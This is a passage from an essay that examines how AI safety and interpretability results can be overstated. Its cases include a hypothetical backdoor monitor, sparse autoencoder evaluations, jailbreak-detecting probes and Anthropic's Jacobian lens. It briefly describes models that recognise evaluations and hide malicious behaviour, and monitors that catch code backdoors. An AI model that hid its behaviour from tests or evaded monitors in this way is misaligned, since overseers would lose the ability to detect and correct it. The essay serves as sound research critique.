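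The essay is weaker as evidence of other people's motives. It relies partly on memory, and its author knows how events turned out. A researcher could have believed the overhang argument for good reasons and still been wrong. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher whom the essay criticises at length, has published a defence of his early work on training models with human feedback. The author is also promoting their own alternative mission for the field. Most of the essay is about whether alignment work sped up AI development, so it is only indirect evidence of whether researchers exaggerated the success of a particular safety method.

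Defenders of the forums can reply that criticism there is fast, public and often harsher than peer review. Even the quickest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and by then the models it tested may be out of date. Some overworked reviewers in computer science use ChatGPT to do their reviews, which ICML, a major machine learning conference, has condemned. On a forum, a critic can point out a missing baseline on the day a result appears, and everyone can see whether the authors answer. *What just happened?* names the field's best-known figures and accuses them of rationalising, which few peer reviewers would do. Researchers sometimes correct themselves in public too, as the non-profit Redwood Research did over one of its projects.

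This is good evidence that people in AI safety do criticise each other. But a harsh critic may still share the authors' assumptions, friends and funders, and most criticism on a forum comes from people who have read a result without trying to reproduce it. A careful reader could notice that the monitor's builders had barely tuned the code reader, but someone would have to run the monitor on a new model to find out that it catches 55 backdoors instead of 92.

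## Where a result can be tilted between experiment and headline

A team could tilt a result, such as the claim that its monitor catches 92% of backdoors, without falsifying anything. Researchers choose the task, the measure, the baseline, how many variants to try, which examples to show, and how to word the abstract and the announcement. These choices have no single right answer, and motivated reasoning can push most of them in the same direction.

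Suppose a fair test would use three kinds of planted backdoor, keep false alarms to 1% and compare the monitor with a carefully tuned code reader. On that test the monitor catches 70% of backdoors and the code reader 80%, so the cheaper method is better. The team leader believes in the monitor and makes four choices that each seem reasonable to her:

| Choice (each added to those above it) | Monitor | Code reader |
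|---|---|---|
| Fair test | 70% | 80% |
| Leave out the hardest kind of backdoor | 82% | 84% |
| Allow 5% false alarms instead of 1% | 87% | 86% |
| Use a barely tuned code reader | 87% | 74% |
| Report the best of ten monitors | 92% | 74% |

A ten-point deficit has become an 18-point lead, and she could defend every step to a colleague.

### The task

The monitor catches 88% of backdoors that consist of a hidden password and 76% of those that disable a security check, but only 46% of those spread over several files. After seeing the last score, the team leader drops the backdoors spread over several files because she decides they are too contrived to be a useful test. She may be right, but she would probably have kept them if the monitor had caught 95%.

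*Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviews papers that use machine learning to solve the equations describing how fluids move. The main attraction of these methods is speed, yet the review lists six papers that gave running times for only some of the equations they solved.

A task can also be easier than the team realises. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent built to work out what the components of a language model do. When the team tested whether it could reproduce researchers' published explanations in six cases, it appeared competitive with the human experts. But the model behind the agent showed signs of having memorised at least one of the published answers, and it could guess others from superficial clues. The team found these problems by checking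 its own good result, which motivated reasoning usually prevents researchers from doing.

Readers can sometimes spot a convenient task because the paper gives no reason for choosing it, or because the methods section describes a category that is missing from the results.

### The measure

The monitor gives each program a suspicion score and flags any that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more backdoors but also flags more clean programs. When the team leader raises the allowed false alarm rate from 1% to 5%, the monitor's detection rate rises by five points and the code reader's by only two, which puts the monitor ahead. She reasons that a reviewer can tolerate five false alarms in a hundred. In a million real sessions, however, staff would check about 50,000 harmless ones instead of 10,000.

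Interpretability researchers have similar freedom in choosing how to measure an effect. To find the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour, they often replace one part's activity with its activity on a different input and see how much the output changes. They can measure the change in the raw scores the model gives to possible next words, or in the probabilities computed from those scores. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, warn that this choice alone can reverse the ranking of which parts seem important. Either measure can be defended, so a team can try both and report the one that gives the tidier result.

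Researchers can also leave out an unflattering measure. McGreivy and Hakim took a random sample of 60 papers on a machine-learning method that specialists know to be slower than standard ones. Only seven compared its speed with that of a standard method, five of them in the abstract. Of 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard method, 61 put the comparison in the abstract.

That contrast exaggerates the bias, because the 76 papers had to report speed or cost somewhere to qualify for the review, while the other 60 did not. Some of the 53 papers may also have left out the comparison because the researchers thought the method's slowness was too well known to mention. But a newcomer reading those papers would not learn about the method's main disadvantage.

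It is a warning sign when a team's new paper uses a different measure from its earlier one or omits a number that any user would want. The monitor team could remove most of the doubt by publishing catch rates at several false-alarm rates.

### The baseline

The team has spent two years on the monitor but spends only an afternoon on the code reader used for comparison. With a one-sentence instruction, the code reader catches 74% of backdoors. Careful instructions and a few worked examples would have raised that to 86%. Nobody means to handicap the code reader, but the team would have kept improving its own monitor if it had scored 74%.

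McGreivy and Hakim found 82 papers in their field that compared a machine-learning method with a standard one on speed or the amount of computation needed, and 76 of these claimed that machine learning did better. The baseline was weak in 60 of those 76 papers (79%), strong in 14, and doubtful in two.

Many of the weak comparisons set a fast, rough answer from machine learning against a slow, precise answer from the standard method. The standard method can also run faster if researchers accept a rougher answer, so a comparison at unequal accuracy could make a method look many times faster than itself. In other papers, the standard method was an inefficient one for the problem.

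The reviewers then re-ran ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines. In seven of the ten, the standard method beat machine learning. Of two methods that their developers had reported as up to a thousand times faster, one was about seven times faster and the other was ten times slower.

McGreivy and Hakim mostly chose well-known papers on simpler problems for these re-runs, so seven in ten is not an estimate for the whole field. They also judged the baselines themselves, and as physicists they may have had some allegiance to the standard methods. But they gave papers the benefit of the doubt when unsure. They blame part of the problem on ignorance, since even specialists find it hard to predict which standard method will be fastest on a given equation.

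Papers with strong baselines tended to report smaller improvements, so an unusually large margin is a reason to check the baseline first. A reader can also check whether the same baseline scores higher in another paper. There seems to be no similar count for AI safety, although researchers have complained about weak baselines in work on sparse autoencoders, a popular interpretability tool.

Some teams do report that a simple baseline matched their own method. Haklay and colleagues reported that their agent, which designs its own experiments, did no better overall than the same AI model when asked once to interpret a fixed set of results.

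### The number of variants

Suppose the team builds ten versions of the monitor that differ only in minor settings, such as which layer of the network they read. In the long run, each would catch 87% of backdoors. The team tests each version on only about 125 backdoored programs, so the scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, and most fall between 84% and 90%.

The team reports the version with the highest score. The highest of ten independent scores from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the true value:

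expected best score = 87 + (1.54 × 3) = 87 + 4.6 = 91.6

The team can therefore expect to report about 92%, even though all the versions are equally good. Trying more versions inflates the reported result further, but each extra version adds less. On average, the best of two versions would look about 1.7 points better than it is, the best of 20 about 5.6, and the best of 100 about 7.5.

The usual margin of error applies only to a version chosen in advance, so readers can't rely on it here. A single version has about a 2% chance of scoring more than 6 points above its true value, but with ten versions, the chance that at least one does is about 21%.

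The team can remove the gain by testing the winner once on 125 new programs. The winner came first because of luck with the old programs, and that luck does not carry over, so its expected score is 87% again. The new score might still be 84% or 90%, but it is as likely to be too low as too high. If the team dislikes the new score and tries another version, however, the new programs become part of the selection and the bias returns.

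The full 4.6 points is close to a worst case for ten equally good versions. If all ten are tested on the same programs, they share some of the chance variation in their scores. If they share half the variance, the expected gain falls to about 3.3 points. If some versions really are better than others, part of the winner's lead reflects that difference.

AI developers have been able to select variants in this way on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) identified 27 variants that Meta tested there privately before releasing its Llama 4 models. The site did not require developers to publish all their scores.

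Singh and colleagues could not see the private scores, so they ran a small experiment. They submitted the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

LMArena, which runs the site, replies in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical models' scores have overlapping margins of error, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer who publishes only the best score benefits from this noise. LMArena also says that any developer may submit as many variants as capacity allows, and The Decoder reports that LMArena thinks private testing helps developers find the model people prefer. This is a good reason to test variants, but a developer could still get a fresh score for the winner before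 announcing it. Several of the critics disclose in their paper that they work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

The choice of which version of a method to report is the hardest one for a reader to detect, because the paper need not mention the rejected versions. An oddly specific setting with no explanation may be a clue. Another possible clue is that the paper never mentions using separate data to choose a version and to measure how well it works.

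### The examples

To illustrate the monitor paper, the team leader picks a program whose suspicion score jumps at the line where the backdoor begins. The example is real and explains the method well, but readers cannot tell whether the other programs show a similar jump.

Hand-picked examples are especially weak evidence in interpretability because a large network has so many parts to choose from. Suppose a researcher can find a tidy explanation for one part in 50 by chance. In a network with 10,000 parts, the researcher can find about 200 tidy explanations, more than enough for a long paper, even if the method reveals nothing about how the network works. To judge the examples, a reader has to know how many parts the researcher looked at.

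If researchers compete to show the most striking picture, they will improve how their methods perform in the best case, which can lead the field in the wrong direction. A safety method needs to work in ordinary cases, and often in the worst one, because the backdoor that matters may be the one the monitor misses.

Examples help readers understand a new idea and give researchers something understandable to start from when exploring an unfamiliar network, but they should not be the main evidence. A team can print ten randomly chosen cases and some failures beside its favourite example. Lan and colleagues also recommend running the method on a meaningless case, such as a network with random parameters. If the explanations look just as convincing there, they are not evidence of understanding.

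Haklay and colleagues describe a published label that fit poorly on a wider sample. Earlier researchers had called one component of a small language model a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the word or word fragment just before the current one. On 150 varied texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The label may still be accurate for the narrow task originally studied, but it would mislead anyone using it to predict what the component does elsewhere.

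### The wording of the abstract and announcement

A paper's results section might read, "On two kinds of planted backdoor in one model, the best of our ten monitors caught 92%, with 5% false alarms." In the abstract, this becomes "our monitor catches 92% of backdoors and outperforms a code-reading baseline". The company then announces that it can now detect when an AI model tries to sabotage software.

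Each writer has an ordinary reason to leave out details, because abstracts are short and customers do not care about thresholds. But every omission makes the claim stronger. The results section supports only the weakest claim, that the method has an effect. The abstract adds that it beats a simpler method, and the announcement implies that it reduces risk from real models.

In a review of machine learning for fluid-related partial differential equations, McGreivy and Hakim found three papers that compared their method with a stronger baseline in the main text but based the claim in the abstract on a weaker one. They also examined a random sample of abstracts from the field. Of the 232 that mentioned any favourable or unfavourable result, 220 mentioned only favourable ones, 12 mentioned both, and none mentioned only unfavourable ones.

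Differences between a paper and its announcement are the easiest kind of tilt to catch because both are public. A reader can take the strongest sentence in the announcement and look for the table in the paper that supports it.

### How often results are positive when journals accept studies in advance

Outsiders can seldom observe these choices directly, but registered reports in psychology provide a way to estimate their combined effect. For a registered report, a journal decides whether to publish a study by reviewing its plan, before anyone knows the result. The researchers then have much less to gain from a favourable outcome and much less freedom to change the analysis.

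*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) found that the first hypothesis was supported in 96% of 152 ordinary psychology papers and 44% of 71 registered reports.

If unpublished failures explained the whole gap, a positive result would have to be about 30 times as likely as a negative one to be published in an ordinary journal. That ratio seems too large for publication decisions alone to explain, so researchers probably also turn some negative results into positive ones through choices like the monitor team's. But the two groups of studies may also differ in other ways. For example, researchers might choose registered reports for hypotheses they already doubt.

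In a later study, *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, O'Mahony (2023) tried to make the groups more alike by matching each registered report with two ordinary papers. She counted every hypothesis she could identify. On average, the data at least partly supported 46% of the hypotheses in a registered report and 78% of those in an ordinary paper. To produce this gap, a supported hypothesis would need to be only about four times as likely to appear in print as an unsupported one. The gap remains large, but its size depends heavily on which papers and hypotheses one counts.

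Replications, like those Kunert examined, also suggest that the published record is too positive. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), only 151 of 274 positive claims (55%) held up when researchers retested them.

### Re-tests of defences for image classifiers

The researchers who build a defence usually also choose the attack used to test it. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) checked how well such tests had worked for image classifiers, systems that recognise what a picture shows. A change too slight for a person to notice can fool a classifier, and many researchers had proposed defences.

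Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference in 2018. The developers of each defence claimed it would hold even against an attacker who knew exactly how it worked. Six failed completely and one failed partly under the conditions their developers had set.

The re-testers took every paper at the conference that made this kind of claim without a mathematical proof, so they did not pick easy targets. They had an easier job than the defenders, because one successful attack refutes a defence, while no number of failed attacks proves that it is secure. The developers of one defence that survived had already run all the checks for false security that Athalye and colleagues recommend. In later work on language models, outsiders have similarly defeated many defences that had done well in their developers' own tests.

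### Questions to ask of any paper

- Why did the team choose these tasks, and did it choose them before seeing the results?
- Would another reasonable measure change which method wins?
- How much work went into the baseline, and would its supporters accept the set-up?
- How many versions did the team try, and did it test the winner on fresh data?
- How did the team pick its examples, and where are the random cases and the failures?
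- Which table supports the strongest sentence in the abstract or announcement?
- Has anyone who would gain from finding a failure tried to find one?

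## Interpretability: claims for sparse autoencoders and later tests

Sparse autoencoders were the most fashionable topic in mechanistic interpretability in 2024. For more than a year, researchers judged them mainly by measures that were easy to improve, and only then compared them seriously with simpler methods. Researchers who had built sparse autoencoders ran several of the most damaging comparisons.

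### How sparse autoencoders and linear probes work

A language model represents each word or word fragment in a text as a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the list has 2,304 numbers. A single number rarely has a single meaning and may rise for several unrelated topics. A common explanation is that the model stores more concepts than it has numbers by giving each concept its own direction, a particular pattern across the whole list. Few concepts are relevant at any moment, so they seldom interfere with each other.

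A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to undo this packing. It rewrites the list of numbers, x, as a sum of features:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here dⱼ is the direction of feature j, and zⱼ is how active that feature is. The autoencoder has many features but leaves nearly all of them at zero. In one typical set-up for Gemma 2 2B it has 73,728, of which about 160 are active at a time. In the standard version, training minimises

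(error in rebuilding x)² + λ × (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term penalises lost information, and the second penalises using many features at once. Researchers set λ to balance the two. After training, researchers or another language model look at the texts that activate each feature and give the feature a label, such as "mentions of living rooms". Neither term rewards features for being meaningful, so training does not guarantee that they will be.

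A linear probe is much simpler. A researcher collects examples with and without some property, such as harmful intent, and fits one weight to each number in the list. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, adds the results and flags the text if the total is high enough. The backdoor monitor in the earlier examples could be a linear probe. A probe takes little compute, but it needs labelled examples and detects only what those examples show.

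Researchers can also train a probe on an autoencoder's features instead of the raw numbers. If the features match real concepts, a probe that uses a few of them should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training examples.

### What proponents claimed in 2023 and 2024

The best-supported claim was that the method has an effect. In 2023 two groups, one at Anthropic, reported that sparse autoencoders found interpretable features in small models, such as features for DNA sequences and legal terms. Other teams soon extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Gemma 2. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) lists these results among the benefits that made the method popular.

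There was much less evidence that sparse autoencoders beat simpler methods. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) cites only a few studies in which autoencoders helped with a practical task, such as removing bias from a classifier. Each examined a single example, and some used weaker baselines than others. Anthropic also reported in October 2024 that, in a study of biology-related misuse, probes on autoencoder features slightly outperformed ordinary probes.

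Several teams had independently found understandable features in different models, but hardly anyone had checked whether those features had the practical advantages claimed for them. Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only two earlier negative results on practical tasks. In one, single neurons separated geographic facts better than autoencoder features did. In the other, the features were worse than baseline methods at making a model forget knowledge about bioweapons.

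The idea that sparse autoencoders would reduce risk from frontier models was mostly a hope. Sam Marks, who has published positive results with the method, wrote that many researchers, perhaps most, saw it as a step towards "enumerative safety", a plan to obtain an accurate and complete account of what a model computes and check it for anything dangerous.

### The test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 datasets that each pose a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. They ran the texts through Gemma 2 9B, recorded its internal activity and trained probes on that activity to answer the questions. They repeated the main experiments on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

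Their comparison imitates a practitioner who can choose among five standard kinds of classifier, all trained on the raw activity. For each dataset, the practitioner picks the classifier that does best on one set of examples and then scores it on fresh ones. The researchers then added autoencoder probes to the options and repeated the exercise. Because the practitioner picks the classifier before the final test, a lucky score on the first set of examples could not inflate the result.

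With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, but average performance fell slightly. An extra tool can make things worse if it sometimes wins the first round by luck. The researchers had not expected a gain here, because an autoencoder loses some information when it rewrites the activity. They expected its advantage to appear in four harder conditions:

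- very little training data, down to two examples
- a lopsided mix of yes and no answers, down to 5% of one kind
- wrong labels on up to half the training examples
- test texts that differ from the training texts, for example because they are in another language

Autoencoder probes gave no average gain in any of the four conditions. With scarce or imbalanced data, the practitioner chose an autoencoder probe for up to 40 datasets, but average performance did not improve. In the other two conditions, the practitioner would have had no reliable way to choose, so the researchers compared an autoencoder probe directly with an ordinary one. The ordinary probe did better on average.

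The feature labelled "mentions of living rooms" shows one way a probe can fail. The researchers measured how often it ranked a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. The feature scored 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on French text. It had learned an English phrase rather than the meaning its label described, so it did not respond to the French for "living room" at all.

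Kantamneni and colleagues also tried to explain Anthropic's earlier positive result. Anthropic had summarised each text by taking the highest value of every feature, and had done the same to the raw numbers for its baseline. This suits features but not raw numbers, which mean little individually. When Kantamneni and colleagues used this method for the features but not the baseline, the share of datasets on which the autoencoder probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they also gave the baseline a suitable way to combine information from the whole text. These percentages match one, nine and four wins out of 46 datasets, although the paper mentions 60. With counts this small, and without Anthropic's dataset, the researchers could show only that a weak baseline could have produced Anthropic's advantage, not that it did.

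One of their results favours the autoencoder more than their summary suggests. In a well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, they noticed an autoencoder feature that often did not match the labels. A majority vote of three language models classed about 25% of the labels as wrong. An ordinary probe could also reveal the problem, but the single feature was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences, probably because the probe was trained on the incorrect labels.

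### Google DeepMind's test on harmful intent

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, published the results of a test closer to a real safety task. They wanted to detect harmful user requests, even inside a jailbreak, which is wording designed to get past a model's safety training. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks the probes had not seen. The test also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous text.

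Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect, even on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. A probe using a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. A probe using about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, where the team had predicted that autoencoder probes would beat linear probes.

The team then suspected that the comparison was unfair, because it had trained its autoencoders on general text instead of conversations. Further training on conversations closed only about half the gap. Motivated reasoning often starts with looking for flaws in an unwelcome result, but this check made the result more convincing, because the autoencoders still performed worse after the additional training.

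The one positive result was that the autoencoder helped the researchers find a flaw in their data. While looking through its features, they found one that responded to question marks, which showed them that only their harmless examples contained questions. A probe could therefore have identified those examples by punctuation alone. Correcting this improved the data for the linear probes as well, so the final scores slightly understate what the autoencoder contributed. The team thought it could probably have found the flaw by simpler means, given more time.

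The team announced that it would reduce its basic research on sparse autoencoders and speculated that the field had invested too much in them. It did not call them useless. It said the harmful-intent test alone would not have justified the decision, and it also cited other groups' negative results on steering models and removing knowledge, as well as known defects in the features.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both the DeepMind test and the 113-dataset test, so the agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups would be. But Apollo Research also found that linear probes beat autoencoder probes when it tested them on detecting deceptive behaviour.

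### Comparisons with random features

Korznikov and colleagues tested the more basic claim that sparse autoencoders discover the concepts a model uses. Nobody knows the true list of concepts in a real model, so they built artificial data from 3,200 features they chose, with about 20 active at a time. They trained four types of autoencoder on this data and counted how many of the true features each recovered.

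When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, three of the four types of sparse autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. All four could still account for about 71% of the variation in the data, a score researchers would normally find reassuring. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so at least that version of the task was solvable.

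The autoencoders mostly missed the rare features. This could be a serious problem for safety, because a feature for planning to deceive a user would probably be rare.

On real models, Korznikov and colleagues compared normal autoencoders with versions in which they had fixed an important part at random. In one version the features' directions were random, and in another they had to stay close to a random starting point. In a third, what triggered each feature was random. These are the scores for one type of autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B:

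| Measure | Normal training | Random directions | Near-random directions | Random triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of activity explained | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Detecting a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Changing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The last row comes from tests such as making a model place Paris in Japan without changing the language Parisians speak. The researchers also had a language model use a feature's label to predict which texts would activate that feature. Its accuracy was 0.90 for normal autoencoders and 0.87 for the random baseline.

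A method that had found the model's concepts should beat random directions by a wide margin. However, the abstract overstates the result by saying that the random versions "match" normal ones. It takes the best random version on each measure, so the scores for detecting concepts and changing facts come from different versions. In the appendix, normal training did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on the first task and 20 of 30 on the second. Critics of a method can also overstate their results. The conclusion is more careful, and presents the work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not a verdict on the method.

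*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar criticism of the whole field. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found "brain activity" related to the people's emotions, because it tested many places in the brain without allowing for chance.

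Méloux and colleagues produced a comparable result with a language model whose parameters they had set at random. They gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and trained a probe on its activity. The probe did better than chance at predicting whether a review was positive, although the model had learned nothing. A random network's activity still depends on its input words, so a probe can pick up some information about them. Méloux and colleagues also cite earlier work in which sparse autoencoders found apparently meaningful features in random networks.

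Linear probes can therefore also produce false discoveries. A probe that detects harmful requests in new data is a useful detector however it works, but its success does not show that the model itself uses a concept of harm. Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating each analysis on a randomised copy of the network. This check removed some false findings about probes and made others look weaker, but they consider passing it a very low bar.

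### How the optimism lasted

Researchers had known about this kind of check for years. Méloux and colleagues describe a 2018 paper showing that a popular method for explaining image classifiers produced plausible pictures even for a scrambled network. Computing time wasn't a good reason to skip the check either, since each autoencoder that Korznikov and colleagues trained took about 12 hours on a single processor.

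A likelier reason is that results on the usual measures kept improving. A team could show that its new type of autoencoder reconstructed a model's activity more accurately with the same number of features, which was a real improvement and enough for a paper. Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight types published between October 2023 and December 2024, when results on the standard measures were steadily improving, and found no significant improvement on their probing tasks.

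This didn't require anyone to lie. Researchers used the standard measures because the true concepts were unknown and the measures were easy to calculate. But those who hoped the method would work also had little reason to look for a harder test while the easy ones gave good results. A company with customers may have a better incentive. Goodfire, for example, designed some later autoencoders partly for how well they steer a model's behaviour.

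Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels wrote in a forum post that promising results for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) repeatedly fooled them at first, but that the advantage disappeared whenever they worked hard on a baseline. They found this discouraging because "we really wanted SAEs to win!"

Some negative results may never have reached readers. Kantamneni and colleagues knew of two, perhaps because few people had tried practical tasks or because few had published their failures. The DeepMind team released its findings as an informal post because it did not think they would make a good paper. Outsiders might never have seen those findings without a forum that accepts such posts.

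Negative results were still published, largely by people with a stake in the method. Rajamanoharan and Nanda had helped develop one of the leading types of autoencoder and produce the public collection that both of their tests used. Korznikov and colleagues had published their own type of autoencoder in 2025. Their experience also makes their results harder to dismiss, because a defender of the method can't easily say the researchers didn't know how to use it.

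These researchers also had less to lose than the leader of the backdoor monitor team, whose skills would become much less valuable if monitors failed. Someone who can train a sparse autoencoder can also train a linear probe, and could still find work studying models' internals if sparse autoencoders failed. Publishing negative results also brought the DeepMind team some credit. A LessWrong moderator selected its post for special attention, partly because it reported those results and explained how they had changed the team's plans.

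### Whether leaving an agenda creates its own bias

In its post, the DeepMind team also announced a new direction. It planned to compare different versions of a model, study models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive, and interpret models that reason in writing.

A team in this position can gain from declaring its old agenda weak. Leaving sparse autoencoders looks like good judgement if they are a dead end, but if they were close to succeeding, the team has given up its lead. Managers are also more likely to fund new work if the old work looks finished, and a reputation for candour may make readers trust the team's next claim more.

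The post shows little sign of exaggeration. It reports what the autoencoders did well, and says the team had become unsure whether even a perfect autoencoder should beat a linear probe on this task. The method that performed best was also an old, widely used one that the team had not developed.

The result would also be more suspect if the team had decided to drop the method before running the experiment. The post describes the project as an attempt to find out whether the method was worthwhile. In the comments, a team member wrote that the decision followed several failures, and that colleagues disagreed about how much the harmful-intent test should count. Outsiders cannot check this account, but they can ask whether the team's new methods beat simple baselines on tasks like the one the old method failed.

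### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

Marks thinks critics drew the wrong lesson from the probing tests. He argues that even a sparse autoencoder that captured every concept perfectly might not make a better classifier, because using only a few sensible concepts does not necessarily make a classifier more reliable. Another commenter noted that a linear probe is almost the ideal tool for finding a property that people have already defined and labelled, while an autoencoder starts with less information. These are good reasons not to treat the tests as conclusive. But both research teams had expected the autoencoders to have an advantage in difficult conditions, so the tests did refute a prediction by knowledgeable proponents.

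The disagreement is partly about what interpretability is for. Pragmatic researchers value a method if it helps with a task that matters now, even if it gives an incomplete understanding of the network. Ambitious researchers want to recover the actual computation a network performs, ideally all of it.

The main argument for ambitious methods such as sparse autoencoders is that a probe finds only what somebody thought to look for. If a future model has a dangerous behaviour that nobody has imagined, there will be no labelled examples to train a probe on. Sparse autoencoders need no labels and have already revealed unexpected things, such as the question marks in DeepMind's data. A member of the DeepMind team also accepted that simple methods that explain today's models may not work on later ones.

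Marks sees more value in cases where people know what they are looking for but cannot collect examples that isolate it. Suppose developers want to know whether a model gives the answer it believes or the answer it expects its human judge to believe. If the two always agree in the available data, no probe can learn the difference, but someone who understands the model's internals might still find it. Another commenter doubted that such cases would be common if researchers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

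In Marks's best demonstration, he and his colleagues took a classifier that guessed people's occupations partly from their gender and used autoencoder features to remove gender's influence, without any examples labelled by gender. He has since acknowledged that deleting gendered words also works well, so the task was easier than he had thought. He also reports that an ordinary text search did well in an exercise where auditors looked for a model's hidden flaw. Neither admission refutes his argument, but together they remove much of the evidence that interpretability was needed.

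Méloux and colleagues report that several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well. There may therefore be no single true account to recover, which is a deeper problem for the ambitious view. The DeepMind team also doubts that "true concepts" necessarily exist. If they don't, a partial explanation that predicts behaviour may be the best anyone can get.

The two camps also disagree about how well a method's present usefulness predicts its future usefulness. Smith and colleagues assumed that if sparse autoencoders were ever going to help with the hardest problems, they should already make something new possible. Despite their results, Kantamneni and Engels noted that many scientific advances took years to become useful. That argument can justify more research, but it is not evidence that the research is working, and a proponent can repeat it after every failure. It would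 be more convincing if the proponent said in advance what result would change their mind, and by when.

### Anthropic's 2026 work on what models are ready to say

Anthropic has continued to make large claims for interpretability. Its paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens. Like a sparse autoencoder, the lens treats concepts as directions in a model's activity. For each word or word fragment in the vocabulary, it finds the direction that, on average across 1,000 sample texts, makes the model more likely to produce that word or fragment, now or later. Applied to the activity at one moment, the lens gives a ranked list of words that the model is ready to use but may never write.

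The main evidence that the lens reveals something real comes from experiments that altered these directions. In one, the researchers replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage. When asked what language the passage was in, the model answered French, and its word for "hello" changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour". But when it continued the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. This is stronger evidence than a plausible label because the intervention changed some behaviours but not others, as the theory predicts.

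The paper also reports using the lens in safety audits. In some tests the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model had recognised an evaluation. When the researchers suppressed the corresponding directions, the model sometimes showed malicious behaviour that had otherwise stayed hidden. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". If the method works reliably, it would help with evaluation awareness, which weakens many launch tests.

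However, a person who already knows that a model is malicious will easily recognise "trick" as important in a list of words, while an auditor with an unfamiliar model has to decide which of many lists matter. Gurnee and colleagues say that the lens is incomplete. In its basic form it covers only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, and its output is mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the model's layers. They also say it works in some layers where an older technique, the logit lens, fails. An auditor would also want to know whether Gurnee and colleagues' lens finds more than a linear probe, or a second AI model that reads the transcript.

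Outsiders have begun to check the work. Anthropic invited several experts to comment and published their responses as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One of them, Nanda, repeated some of the findings on an open model. He was a good choice because he works for a competitor and had helped produce the negative results on sparse autoencoders. Hugging Face's *J-Space* also reproduces a small example on an open model. These checks support the claim that the lens has an effect outside Anthropic's models, but they do not show that it would detect a dangerous model.

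Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache have a different kind of stake in the paper, because they helped to develop the theory of human consciousness that inspired it. According to that theory, the brain makes a small selection of information available to many processes at once. They called the discovery of something similar in a language model "a landmark in consciousness research", and it would be a success for their theory too. They still criticised an early draft for not showing that concepts enter this shared space in the all-or-nothing way their theory requires, and Anthropic added experiments that partly supply the evidence.

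Anthropic's public announcement, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), opens with the same comparison to conscious thought. The paper takes no position on whether models have experiences, and Hugging Face concludes that the findings do not settle the question. For safety, the comparison matters much less than whether the lens can expose what a model conceals. Anthropic could test this by giving outside auditors models with flaws the auditors don't know about and letting only half of them use the lens.

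Publishing negative results about sparse autoencoders does not seem to have kept critics from working in the field. Liang (2026), in slides for a reading group, lists a Subhash Kantamneni as a co-author on Anthropic's paper about the lens, presumably the same researcher who had wanted sparse autoencoders to succeed.

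## Oversight and safety training: claims and later tests

Researchers working on oversight and safety training have also published some of the most damaging evidence about their own methods. In an early case, Redwood Research announced a success in 2022 and said later that year that it had oversold the result.

### Redwood's injury classifier

Redwood wanted to build an AI filter that would not fail even when people tried to trick it. Redwood chose injuries in fiction as a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote the next one. A second model, the classifier, estimated the probability that somebody was injured in the new sentence. If the estimate was above a set threshold, the system threw the sentence away and tried again.

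The main technique was adversarial training. Contractors wrote sentences that described an injury but got past the classifier, and the team then trained the classifier on those sentences. In later rounds the contractors had a tool that suggested which words to change.

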